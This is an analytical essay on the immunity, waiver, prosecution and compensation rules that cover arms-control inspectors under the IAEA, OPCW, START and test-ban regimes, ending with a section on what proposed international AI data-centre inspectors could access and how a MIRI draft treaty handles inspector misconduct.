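The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties also protect the team's offices and living quarters. According to the US government's analysis, the test-ban rule covers even hotel rooms. START protected only the living quarters of monitors, who stayed at missile plants to watch what left the gates. The police could lawfully enter the hotel room of a START inspector on a short visit, but could not read his papers.

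| | IAEA inspector | OPCW inspector | START inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest during the mission | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Trial for a private act during the mission | Possible | Only after a waiver | Only after a waiver |
| Hotel room | No specific protection | Protected | Not protected |
| Papers | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Immunity after leaving the country | Official acts only | Official acts only | Official acts only |
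| Who can waive immunity | The agency | The Director-General | The inspector's government |
| Wording on waiver | "Right and the duty" | "May" | "May" |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, samples are inviolable, but equipment is inviolable only if the OPCW has approved it. At the border, officials may compare each item with its description and certificates and keep out anything that does not match. An inspector could not claim inviolability for a hidden recorder, but officials may not search her by force, so they might never find it.

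Under the test-ban treaty, the inspected state may examine every photograph, measurement and sample, and may keep photographs of sensitive sites unrelated to the inspection. This would stop some kinds of spying without anyone having to waive an inspector's immunity. An observer from the state that requested the inspection has the same personal immunity as the inspectors, but that immunity does not cover samples or equipment. According to the US government's analysis, this exception prevents observers from using their immunity to carry unauthorised items in or out.

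### After the mission

Immunity for official acts continues after the mission. An inspector who returns as a tourist ten years later is still protected for what she wrote in her report. Under the treaties with diplomatic-type immunity, protection for private acts ends when she leaves the country. In principle, the inspected state could then charge her for injuring a pedestrian while off duty, and arrest her if she came back on holiday.

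Under START, such a charge could lead to an inspector's removal even if he never stood trial. If he was under indictment in the inspected state, that state could notify his government, which then had to strike him from the list of inspectors and recall him if he was in the country. The inspected state did not need a waiver to do this.

Misconduct that an inspector commits through the job is harder to classify as official or private, because the agreements do not define an official act. An inspector who photographs a forbidden building is carrying out an inspection, perhaps with the organisation's own camera, but nobody at headquarters asked for the photograph. During a visit under the Chemical Weapons Convention the distinction hardly matters, because the inspector is immune either way. It matters for an OPCW inspector as soon as she has gone home, and for an IAEA inspector from the start.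 If the photograph was an official act, a court cannot try the case without a waiver, but if it was a private act, there may be no immunity left to waive.

Leaks raise the same problem. An employer could argue that betraying secrets is the opposite of an official duty, and a defence lawyer could reply that the inspector was discussing his work with colleagues. The argument for immunity is weakest for an inspector who has already left the organisation. Brendan Whelan, for instance, spoke to his former OPCW colleagues about Douma after his contract expired, so those conversations could hardly have been official acts.

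### Who decides whether an act was official

The International Court of Justice has given two advisory opinions on the immunity of UN experts on missions. Both cases concerned human rights experts rather than arms inspectors, but UN inspectors who are not staff have immunity under the same section of the 1946 convention.

A UN human rights body had asked Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian, to write a report on human rights and youth. The Romanian government kept him from travelling to do this work and told the UN that he was ill. In its opinion of 15 December 1989, the Court held unanimously that he was an expert on a mission. It found that the convention protected him even if he did not travel, and that he could rely on it against his own government unless that government had made a valid reservation.

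Romania had made a reservation refusing to be bound by a different clause of the 1946 convention. Under that clause, if the UN and a member state disagree about what the convention means, the UN asks the Court for an opinion, which both sides must accept as decisive. The Court could still advise the UN, which had asked under its general powers, but Romania did not have to follow the answer. Burkina Faso has made a similar reservation to the IAEA agreement, and insists that every party to a dispute must consent before it goes to the Court.

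In the second case, Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer who reported to the UN on the independence of judges and lawyers, criticised some Malaysian court cases in a 1995 magazine interview. Companies involved in those cases sued him for defamation. The UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, issued a finding that Cumaraswamy had spoken in the course of his mission. The Malaysian government sent its courts a certificate about his status that did not mention the finding, and the courts refused to stop the case.

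On 29 April 1999 the Court held by 14 votes to one that he was immune. It said that national courts must give the Secretary-General's finding "the greatest weight" and may set it aside only "for the most compelling reasons". It also held that the government should have told the courts about the finding, and that the courts should have decided the question of immunity before anything else in the case. This time the opinion was decisive, because Malaysia had made no reservation.

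An organisation's view therefore creates a strong presumption that an act was official, but a national court can still reject that view in an extreme case. If a UN inspector stabbed someone in a bar and the Secretary-General called it an official act, a judge could presumably disagree. The same reasoning should apply to the IAEA, whose agreement has nearly the same wording and also makes the Court's opinion decisive. It is less certain to apply to the OPCW, because the Chemical Weapons Convention has its own rules on immunity and disputes.

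The presumption favours organisations that want to protect honest inspectors. It is less reassuring when an organisation has something to hide, because the official who decides whether the conduct was part of the job might also be embarrassed by a trial. He could classify a leak as a private act to disown a critic, or a botched inspection as an official act to keep it out of court.

### How a waiver works

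Whoever holds the immunity decides whether to waive it. For UN officials and experts, this is the Secretary-General, or the Security Council if the Secretary-General is accused. Under the 1959 agreement, it is the IAEA. The OPCW's Director-General decides for OPCW inspectors, and the head of the test-ban organisation would decide for that organisation's inspectors. Under START, the inspector's government decided.

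None of these agreements sets out how to ask for a waiver. A prosecutor in the inspected state would normally go through the foreign ministry, which would write to the organisation or the other government. Whoever has the power to waive immunity can also do so without a request. The OPCW's Director-General, for example, might do so after investigating a serious leak.

Whoever holds the power to waive immunity then applies a test with two conditions, nearly the same in all the agreements. Immunity must be preventing justice from being done, and lifting it must not harm the interests of the organisation or the working of the treaty. If an OPCW inspector punches a waiter in a hotel bar, the local court cannot try her without a waiver, so the first condition is met. The second should also be easy to meet, because the trial need not reveal anything about chemical plants.

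Deciding whether to waive immunity is much harder when the charge is spying. The prosecutor would want the inspector's notes and her colleagues' testimony, and the trial might expose how the organisation chooses what to examine. The inspected state might also have invented the charge to get rid of her. A sensible Director-General would ask for the evidence first, and would probably refuse to waive immunity if he received none. An inspector who really was spying would then keep her immunity if the state withheld its evidence to protect its sources.

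The UN and the IAEA have "the right and the duty" to waive immunity when both conditions are met, while under the three treaties the holder "may" do so. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the duty applies only when the organisation itself believes the conditions are met. A prosecutor who disagrees with the Secretary-General's decision can ask his government to raise it with the UN, but cannot ask a local judge to overrule it.

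Under all three treaties a waiver "must always be express", so a court cannot infer one from the Director-General's silence, or from his decision to dismiss the inspector or send the police a file. In the UN and IAEA agreements this requirement appears only in the clause on the organisation's own immunity, but a careful judge would want a written statement for a staff member as well.

The statement also needs to specify what it covers. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Director-General may waive "immunity from jurisdiction", meaning protection from the courts. Separate clauses ban the arrest of inspectors and protect their papers. Under a literal reading, a waiver might let a court try an inspector whom the police still could not detain. In its analysis of the test-ban treaty, the US government describes the identical clause there more broadly, as a power to waive privileges and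 immunities in general. A Director-General who wants a trial to go ahead could avoid the problem by covering arrest and documents in the same letter.

Prosecutors may also struggle to obtain documents from the UN and the IAEA, whose archives are inviolable wherever they are held. Waiving an employee's immunity does not open the archives, so either organisation could waive an inspector's immunity and still withhold the files that would prove him guilty or innocent. Both have agreed to cooperate with national authorities to help the administration of justice, but neither agreement defines how far this applies to the organisation's own records.

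START had the same test, but each government had to apply it to its own officials. If Washington or Moscow had ordered an inspector to spy, it was very unlikely to conclude that a trial would not harm the treaty. A waiver was more plausible for a theft or a car accident, where the inspector had acted on his own and his government had no secret to protect.

### Complaints about abuse of immunity

A state can complain that an inspector is abusing his immunity without asking to put him on trial. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the test-ban treaty, such a complaint leads only to consultations between the state and the Director-General. If they agree that an abuse occurred, they must prevent it from happening again, but the rules on immunity do not cover what happens if they disagree.

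START was slightly firmer. If the consultations established an abuse, the inspector's government had to take the measures needed to prevent another. But both governments took part in the consultations, so the inspector's government could deny that anything had happened.

The IAEA has the most complete procedure for handling alleged abuse of privileges. If consultations between the state and the agency fail, the International Court of Justice decides whether abuse occurred, unless the parties agree on another method. If abuse is found, the state may withhold the abused privilege after notifying the agency. For example, a state that proved that inspectors had smuggled goods in sealed courier bags could refuse to treat those bags as protected. It could not block inspections, because the agreement forbids it to interfere with the agency's principal activities.

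This seems a fairly good arrangement, since it gives the state a real remedy without letting it decide its own case, but it is slow. The Court took about eight months to answer the question about Cumaraswamy, and by then more than three years had passed since his interview. A state that feared an inspector was copying secrets would delist him long before the Court ruled.

### Waivers in practice

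There seems to be no public record of any organisation or government waiving an arms inspector's immunity. The OPCW called the Douma breaches deliberate and serious, but it announced no waiver in its investigation report or in the Director-General's statement presenting the findings. Organisations may still have waived immunity without publicity in minor cases, such as traffic accidents.

Waivers are likely to be rare. An inspector usually spends only days or weeks in the inspected state and may be home before a prosecutor has prepared a request. The state can delist her without proving anything, and the organisation can send a replacement. A trial would also bring publicity that both sides may want to avoid. As a result, nobody outside these organisations can say how long a Director-General would take to decide or how much evidence he would require.

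The wider UN has more experience with waivers. In August 2005 Annan waived the immunity of Alexander Yakovlev, a Russian who worked in the UN's procurement department, at the request of federal prosecutors in New York, who accused him of taking money from companies that wanted UN contracts. The waiver was easy to justify because taking bribes is not part of a procurement officer's job, the UN was one of the victims, and nobody could plausibly claim that the prosecutors were trying to stop the UN from doing its work. An inspector who took money from a chemical company to stay silent would be a similar case, except that the prosecutors might work for the government that had arranged the bribe.

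Since 2008 the Secretary-General has also reported every year to the General Assembly on cases in which the UN has referred credible criminal allegations against its officials and experts to national authorities. The allegations include fraud, theft and sexual abuse. The UN normally refers a case to the accused person's own country, which may be more willing to act than the country where the alleged crime took place and may have courts the UN trusts more. The reports have a serious gap because many governments never tell the UN what they did with the case.

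These reports are a poor guide to how often the UN lifts immunity, because the UN can refer a case to a prosecutor without waiving immunity. The case may involve a private crime that immunity never covered, or the UN may decide about immunity after the referral. The reports do show that an international organisation can publish information about alleged crimes by its own people without naming them. The IAEA and the OPCW do not seem to publish anything comparable about their inspectors.

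### The OSCE monitors in eastern Ukraine

Immunity does little to protect inspectors from captors who ignore it. A mission of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 member states include Russia and Ukraine, had monitored the conflict in eastern Ukraine since 2014. The OSCE evacuated the mission's international staff after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and the mission's mandate ended on 31 March because Russia would not agree to extend it.

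In April, Russian-backed authorities in Donetsk and Luhansk detained several of the mission's Ukrainian employees. That September, a court in Luhansk sentenced two of them, Dmytro Shabanov and Maksym Petrov, to 13 years in prison for treason. In 2024, a court in Donetsk sentenced a third, Vadym Golda, to 14 years for espionage. The OSCE protested that the men had only been doing their official work and demanded their release.

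These men were ceasefire monitors, but an arms inspector could face the same accusation just as easily. Monitors record where troops and weapons are and send the information to an international organisation, which shares it with governments. A hostile prosecutor can describe this as spying. The organisation would normally respond by asserting immunity. A court that respected the immunity would stop the case until the organisation had decided whether to waive it, but the courts in Donetsk and Luhansk went ahead.

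Russia had voted for the mission's mandate along with every other OSCE member, so it could hardly claim that the monitoring was illegitimate. But the separatist authorities had never joined the OSCE, and by 2022 neither they nor Russia had much to lose by ignoring the organization. The mission had closed, so the OSCE could not threaten to stop monitoring, and it had no courts or police.

The three men were also more exposed than their foreign colleagues because they lived in the area. An organisation can fly its international staff out when a host turns hostile, but local employees have homes and families there. Inspectorates also depend on local drivers and interpreters, who may have less legal protection. The IAEA's 1959 agreement, for example, does not count locally recruited staff on hourly pay as officials, so it does not give them even the functional immunity of an ordinary employee.

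## Prosecution, compensation and disputes between states

When immunity no longer protects an inspector, some state still has to be willing and able to prosecute her. A conviction would not compensate a company whose secret she had sold, so the company would also need somebody to sue.

### Which state can prosecute

Three states may be able to try an inspector who leaks a company's secrets. The inspected state can prosecute if she stole the secrets on its territory. Her own state may also be able to, because many countries try their citizens for some crimes committed abroad. The country that hosts her organisation (the Netherlands, for the OPCW) can claim jurisdiction if she handed over the secrets there.

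The inspected state has the strongest motive to prosecute and most of the witnesses, but it probably does not have the inspector in custody. The American arms control lawyer Carnahan pointed out in a 1991 article, *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution*, that industrial espionage may come to light long after the inspector has gone home. A waiver of immunity then has little effect unless she is in the custody of a government that wants to prosecute her.

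Carnahan considered a treaty clause that would oblige every member state to make such leaks a crime and either try suspects or extradite them. The 1979 convention on protecting nuclear material has a similar clause. But he saw two difficulties. A government could use the threat of prosecution to control citizens who are supposed to serve only the organisation. And if the stolen secret had enriched the inspector's own country, people there might regard her as a hero and her punishment might be nominal.

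The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex contains no such clause. It only requires states to cooperate with the Director-General "to the extent possible" in investigating a breach and taking appropriate action.

A preparatory commission worked on the OPCW's internal rules before the convention took effect in 1997. Its confidentiality experts had to discuss who could prosecute after a waiver, including cases of concurrent jurisdiction, where several states have the right to try the same person for the same act. The Preparatory Commission for the OPCW's *Expert Group on Confidentiality Eighth Report* (1995) shows that they did not settle the question, but put some general language into a draft confidentiality policy and recommended further study.

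Under that draft, a state with jurisdiction should start proceedings if the Director-General or a state harmed by the leak asks it to. But each state decides for itself whether its law applies, and the draft sets no order of priority among states that have jurisdiction. When the Director-General waives immunity, he is supposed to consult governments confidentially about possible prosecutions. The inspector may be able to appeal against the waiver under the staff rules. If the appeal took as long as Brendan Whelan's, which ended about five years after the OPCW censured him, a trial might start with very old evidence.

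It seems more likely that no state would try the inspector than that two would both insist on it. The inspected state can't reach her, her own state may have gained from the leak, and the host state, the Netherlands, has little at stake. A Dutch court might be the most neutral of the three, but Dutch prosecutors would have to build a case about a factory in another country for the benefit of a foreign company.

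### The American disclosure offence

A prosecutor also needs a crime to charge. In a country without a specific law on leaks by inspectors, the prosecutor would have to rely on general laws against espionage or the theft of trade secrets.

In 1998 the U.S. Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, much of which is now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code. The Act makes it a crime for American officials to wilfully give a company's confidential information to anyone not authorised to receive it, knowing that the law forbids it. Offenders face up to five years in prison, a fine or both, and can also forfeit property to the government. A final subsection in the Code applies the same rules to employees of the OPCW's secretariat.

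The offence expressly covers former American officials, but that subsection refers only to employees of the OPCW. An inspector who sold a secret after her contract ended could argue that she was no longer an employee and so was not covered.

The offence also applies only to information that the US government has received or acquired. If an inspector noticed a temperature setting that no American official ever recorded, her lawyer could argue that the government had never acquired it. A court might well reject both arguments, but there is no public record of an OPCW inspector being prosecuted under this law, so no court seems to have considered them.

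### Why the OPCW does not pay

The confidentiality annex provides that the OPCW "shall not be held liable for any breach of confidentiality" by members of its secretariat. Its member states had a practical reason to want this rule, because they pay for the OPCW and one large award could use up much of a year's budget.

While diplomats were still negotiating, Carnahan suggested that states give the future organisation complete immunity from suits by American companies in US courts, in exchange for a special procedure to compensate victims quickly. He thought such suits might be possible, and that even filing one could embarrass the US government, since the company's lawyers could demand the organisation's internal records. The annex is less fair than his proposal because it protects the organisation from liability but creates no procedure for compensation.

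Carnahan also proposed sharing the cost of compensation, based on an arrangement between NATO countries. When one country's forces damage property in another, the country where it happened handles the claim under its own law and pays the victim. The country that sent the forces then reimburses 75 per cent. The victim deals with a familiar legal system, and the government that decides the claim has a reason not to be too generous, because it bears a quarter of the cost. Carnahan wanted the inspection organisation to reimburse the inspected state in a similar way. This seems a good idea, because all the member states would then lose money when an inspector leaked information and would have a reason to insist on better security.

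The preparatory commission's experts also had compensation on their agenda in 1995, but they reported that nobody had made a further proposal and referred the matter to the secretariat and national governments for more study. Their draft policy expressly left compensation to the member states, which could make separate arrangements with the OPCW.

Negotiators came a little closer to addressing this problem in a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the treaty banning biological weapons. *Article IV* (Pearson and Sims, 2000) reproduces the text as it then stood. A state could have started a dispute over a breach of confidentiality that damaged one of its companies, and taken it to a commission if 60 days of consultations failed. Another provision would have allowed the organisation's own immunity to be waived, but it was in square brackets, which meant that negotiators had not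 agreed on it. The negotiations collapsed in 2001.

### The commission that settles confidentiality disputes

The annex sends disputes between a state and the OPCW over a breach to the 20-member Confidentiality Commission. Each member state may nominate one of its citizens, and the Conference of the States Parties appoints the members for two-year terms. The 1995 draft rules reserve four places for each of the convention's five regional groups. Members may serve at most three terms in a row, according to the OPCW, and act in a personal capacity rather than for their governments. Those elected for 2023 to 2025 included citizens of Iran, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

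A state that is dissatisfied with the Director-General's report on a leak can ask the commission to meet. The Director-General can do the same if his investigation stalls. The commission may also take disputes that the Conference refers to it, or that two states agree to bring. Companies and individuals have no right to bring a case.

Under the draft rules, five members of the commission, one from each region, would normally mediate. If they fail, the whole commission seeks consensus on its recommendations, but can adopt them by a two-thirds majority of its members, normally 14 votes. It can make a binding decision only in a dispute between two states that agree to this in advance. A state whose company had profited from a leak would have little reason to agree.

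The commission has apparently never decided a case. In 2016 its members practised responding to a request from a state, according to the OPCW (2016). The OPCW (2018) reported that they ran a simulated exercise at their 2018 meeting, and that the OPCW's deputy head considered them well equipped to fulfil their responsibilities "if called upon". The documents in the OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* list include early meeting reports, one member's resignation and several versions of the operating procedures, most recently from 2022, but no decision in a dispute. A settlement could be secret, but the draft rules require the commission to report every year how many disputes it has resolved, so there would probably be some record of a case.

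Yet the rules have been broken. A state must protect confidential information that it receives from the OPCW, and the commission can consider a dispute about a state's failure to do so. Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious* describes how Russia secretly obtained a Swiss laboratory's report on samples from the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, in England. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then quoted the report at a news conference. Fernando Arias, the Director-General, later told the Executive Council, apparently with this episode in mind, that he did not think public discussions with member states were in the organisation's interest. Nobody seems to have taken the matter to the commission. Doing so would have meant an open quarrel with Russia and could have produced only a non-binding recommendation.

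### Claims against the US government

American companies have a better option than the commission, because Congress made the US government pay for some of the losses that inspectors cause. The Constitution already required compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property. But Carnahan expected the government to argue that the inspector or the organisation, not the United States, had taken the secret.

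The 1998 Act removes that defence. A company can sue the US government in the Court of Federal Claims for a taking caused by an OPCW inspector, just as it could if an American official were responsible. The law treats actions under the convention as the government's own actions for a public purpose. District courts can also hear takings claims of up to 10,000 dollars, and only they can hear tort claims for damages, which cover wrongs such as negligence. In either kind of case, the government may not plead sovereign immunity, the rule that a state cannot be sued without its consent.

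The company must notify the State Department, which is the US national authority for the convention, at least a year before it files a taking claim. During that year the department has to pursue whatever diplomatic and other remedies it considers appropriate. The wait does not count towards any deadline for suing.

In court, the company must first make a prima facie case that an inspector or another OPCW official disclosed or took its information without authorisation. If it succeeds, the government must disprove the claim. The judges consider, among other things, how valuable and significant the information was, whether others could already obtain it, and whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection.

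Shifting the burden of proof helps the company a great deal, because companies can seldom show exactly how a secret got from their plant to a competitor. The law covers only the chemical weapons treaty, so it does not help companies that lose secrets to IAEA inspectors.

### Recovering the money from those responsible

Under the Act, the US government should recover whatever it pays. If an inspector's home country directed him to act and then refuses to reimburse the United States, the Attorney General can sue that country in a federal court in Washington, in that country's own courts, or before an international tribunal.

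The Act also requires the government to impose sanctions on an inspector for at least ten years once a court has held the United States liable for what he did. The same sanctions apply to any foreign person or company that knowingly helped or encouraged him to disclose the secret. The government must block their property in the United States, bar American banks from lending to them, and stop sales of arms and certain sensitive technology to them. It must refuse landing rights to their private aircraft, except in an emergency.

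If the president has persuasive information that a foreign country knowingly helped, that country faces at least five years of sanctions, including the loss of American economic and military aid. The president may waive them to protect national security. The government may suspend all these sanctions if the offender pays the United States full compensation.

Under the visa ban, the United States must refuse entry to an OPCW employee who wilfully disclosed a company's secrets, if the disclosure caused a loss for which the government has been held liable. It must also exclude people who trade in such secrets, the officers and controlling shareholders of companies involved in the disclosure, and the spouses and minor children of all these people.

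Most of these penalties depend on a prior ruling against the United States. If the government settled with the company out of court, the inspector and his accomplices could argue that the sanctions did not apply because no one had held the government liable. The penalties may still deter a company that sells to American customers or borrows from American banks, but they would do little to deter a state-owned factory that does neither.

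### A process worth 50 million dollars

Suppose OPCW inspectors visit an American chemical plant in March 2027, and one of them secretly notes the details of a manufacturing process worth $50 million to its owner. In September 2028, a company in the inspector's home country opens a plant that uses the same process.

The American firm could try to sue the inspector, but he is in his home country, and the OPCW might argue that his conduct during the inspection was official and so still covered by immunity. Even if the OPCW waived his immunity and the firm won, he almost certainly would not have 50 million dollars. If an American court convicted him of disclosing the secret, any property he forfeited would go to the US government, not the firm.

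A claim against the OPCW would fail because of the annex. The firm could ask the US government to have the Director-General investigate. If the United States disliked his report, it could take the dispute to the Confidentiality Commission. A finding against the inspector would be useful evidence, but the OPCW would still owe the firm nothing. The firm might not see the full report, because the draft policy does not give companies a right to a copy.

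The firm could also sue its foreign competitor. The 1998 Act lets American companies claim damages in a US district court from foreign companies that acquire or use property as a result of an inspector's wrongdoing. This is probably the best route if the competitor has money or customers in the United States. If all the competitor's assets are in its home country, the firm would have to persuade a court there to enforce an American judgment against a local employer.

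Suing the inspector's home country would be harder. Under the U.S. Code (2022), a foreign state can lose its immunity when its officials or employees cause a loss of property in the United States while doing their jobs. But the inspector worked for the OPCW, so this exception might not apply. Carnahan also noted that it was unclear whether stealing a secret for use abroad counted as a loss in the United States.

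The firm can still sue the US government. If it gives notice in October 2028, it can file its claim a year later. It has to show that the inspector probably took the process, although a hacker or a former employee could have taken it, or the competitor could have developed it independently. Records of the visit could help. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999), proposed rules for carrying out the Act, the Commerce Department leads the team that escorts the inspectors. Its officials should know which rooms the inspector entered and what he asked to see, although they work for the government that the firm is suing.

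If the firm makes its prima facie case and the government can't disprove it, the firm should get compensation. It may not get the full 50 million, because it still has the process and has lost only exclusive use of it. But it can collect from a defendant that can pay, without finding the inspector or suing anyone abroad.

American taxpayers would then have to bear the loss unless the government could recover it. If the inspector had acted on his own, the Attorney General could not use the Act's special right to sue the inspector's home country. If the inspector had acted on orders, his government would probably deny it. The US government might recover something by blocking the competitor's American assets, if the competitor had any and had knowingly encouraged the leak. The OPCW owes nothing under the annex, but under a cost-sharing scheme with NATO's percentages it would have owed the United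 States 37.5 million dollars of a 50 million dollar payment.

A firm in a country without a comparable law would be much worse off. It could still try to sue the inspector or the competitor, but its own government might deny responsibility because an international inspector had taken the secret.

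## What AI inspectors would have access to and what the proposals say about misconduct

No international AI inspectorate exists, and no government seems to have agreed to admit one. The closest thing to a set of rules for AI inspectors is a draft treaty that American researchers published in 2025. It describes in detail what inspectors could examine but has no clause on their immunity, removal or punishment.

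### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China lead the world in AI, so an inspection agreement would need both of them. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments would start talks by November. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. He also expected them to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

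Neither plan involves anyone visiting a data centre. Each government would decide what to report through the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one side tells the other. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

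Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Three days before the summit, Washington had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Beijing had objected (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The two governments are still fighting over remote access to chips, so they are a long way from giving each other's officials physical access to them.

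### What inspectors would see

AI companies train their largest models on thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors would have to find the chips and then check what they are being used for.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty on these lines in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI is an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of thinking. Scher and colleagues expect such a treaty to arrive in stages. The incident channel that Bessent described resembles part of the second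 stage. In the third, the two governments would test ways of checking chip use, and the full treaty would apply only in the fourth.

The draft bans new training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for those that use between 10^22 and 10^24. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need roughly a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to keep it at a declared site.

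Each state would have 120 days to declare these sites and list the chips in them, with serial numbers where available. It would update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, so inspectors could watch the move. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which use about as much electricity as a large data centre and could conceal one.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests giving each chip a unique identifier that inspectors could compare with the declared inventory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, recommends jointly monitoring the entrances and pointing cameras at the chips. The inspectors would probably install the cameras themselves. In MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of that study, inspectors also look for tampering and audit the site's security,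 perhaps under an arrangement like START. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, proposes checking a data centre's design for hidden rooms, a practice borrowed from the IAEA.

Because knowing where the chips are does not show what they are computing, the MIRI draft would let inspectors measure a site's power use, heat and network traffic, and have the operator declare its workloads and rerun some of them as a check. For training runs above the lower limit, the state would also have to show all the training code and data to the Coalition Technical Body, the secretariat the draft would create. On request, the state would supply the finished model and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

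| What inspectors would examine | Purpose | What a dishonest inspector could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and site locations | To find undeclared chips | Pass the locations to military planners |
| Power, heat and network traffic | To tell training from ordinary use | Reveal how a company uses its chips |
| Entrances, cameras and building design | To stop chips from disappearing | Reveal weak points in the site's security |
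| Training code and data | To find banned methods | Copy trade secrets or personal records |
| Checkpoints and finished weights | To test what the model can do | Copy the model |
| Researchers, in interviews | To find banned research | Recruit or threaten them |

As a last resort, the draft lets states use force to disable AI hardware that someone is using to build superintelligence, so a register of data centre locations could also serve as a list of targets. Iran makes a similar complaint about the information it gives the IAEA.

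Weights are the most valuable item in the table, and they are easy to carry. The 671 billion weights of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone may download, take up about 700 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The draft forbids inspectors to take storage devices or data out of a training facility. When the secretariat's staff examine training data, the draft also requires supervision, a log of what they open, and protection against copying.

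The models that inspectors would see in training would be fairly modest, because the ban on training starts at about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. But companies could keep running their older, larger models at the monitored sites. An inspector counting chips might therefore work a few metres from model weights far more valuable than any the treaty would let inspectors examine.

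An AI inspector might also be on site for months. Chemical weapons inspectors usually leave within days, whereas the draft provides for continuous verification at every declared site, which could include inspectors in person. It also places American and Chinese auditors inside selected organisations, such as former AI laboratories. Scher and colleagues cite the two resident inspectors at each American nuclear power plant as a precedent. A resident inspector learns a site's routines and makes friends there, which would make it easier for him to notice a violation or to steal.

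The draft also gives inspectors a power that OPCW inspectors have never had. No monitored training run could begin without written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and either could refuse or demand changes. An inspector could therefore harm a company without copying anything, for example by delaying its medical model until a competitor in the inspector's own country caught up. Inspectors could also sell their approval. The draft does not require them to give reasons for a refusal, and it sets no time limit for their decisions.

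Some researchers would rather design the inspections so that inspectors see fewer secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers five families of possible AI agreements. In a post about the study, its publisher, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says that ideal verification shows one side that the other is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets. It adds that a scheme suitable for road traffic data might be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make this kind of ideal verification possible for AI. If Harack is right, the best protection against theft by inspectors is to give them no access to valuable secrets.

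But the tools that would replace human access are not ready, so the first AI inspectors would probably see more than later ones. Scher and colleagues think secure monitoring built into the chips could take two to five years to develop, and that until then either somebody must be on site or the chips must be off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring by itself. It also cites an assessment that the most demanding audits, which combine short-notice visits with destructive testing of sample chips and a search for active deception, are not yet feasible.

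### The draft's rules on inspectors

Most of these studies are about how to catch a state that cheats. For example, in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) goes through the IAEA's verification mechanisms one at a time to see how they could be used for AI. Only the MIRI draft has treaty articles, so readers can check it for rules on inspector misconduct.

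Its rules on choosing inspectors depend on the type of inspection. For a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected secret site, both the requesting state and the receiving state must approve the team. The secretariat works with governments to keep lists of approved names. But the inspectors who approve training runs represent the United States and China, and those two countries also provide the embedded auditors. If Brazil trained a model above the lower limit, it would have to receive an American and a Chinese inspector, and no clause lets it reject a particular one.

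The draft has no procedure for objecting to an inspector. A state can withhold its approval of inspectors for a challenge inspection, but the draft doesn't set a deadline, specify whether silence counts as approval, or prevent a state from changing its mind once an inspection is coming. The state must open the site within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, and a government with something to hide could spend those hours rejecting inspectors, which the OPCW's 30-day rule prevents.

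Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, would be an especially difficult case. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without joining the treaty, as it already does with the IAEA. But only parties to the treaty have the right to approve a challenge team, so Taiwan would need a separate agreement before it could turn away an inspector from mainland China.

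Inspectors in a challenge inspection must take "absolute care" with the inspected state's sensitive information and pass on only what is relevant to the treaty. The secretariat must also protect commercial and state secrets. However, another clause requires it to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered, so a French company that showed its training code to the secretariat would in effect be showing it to the US and Chinese governments.

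It is not clear whether this information includes model weights. Under the article on testing, states will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. If a checkpoint counts as information, the two clauses contradict each other. An official who sent one to Washington could then claim he was doing his duty, and a tribunal would find it hard to punish him.

The draft also allows states to use their intelligence services for monitoring and inspections. An intelligence officer could serve openly as an inspector, instead of working under cover as American spies reportedly did at UNSCOM. That may be more honest, since the two governments would probably send such people anyway. But it makes spying harder to define, because the inspected state would have to show that the officer had collected something unrelated to the treaty.

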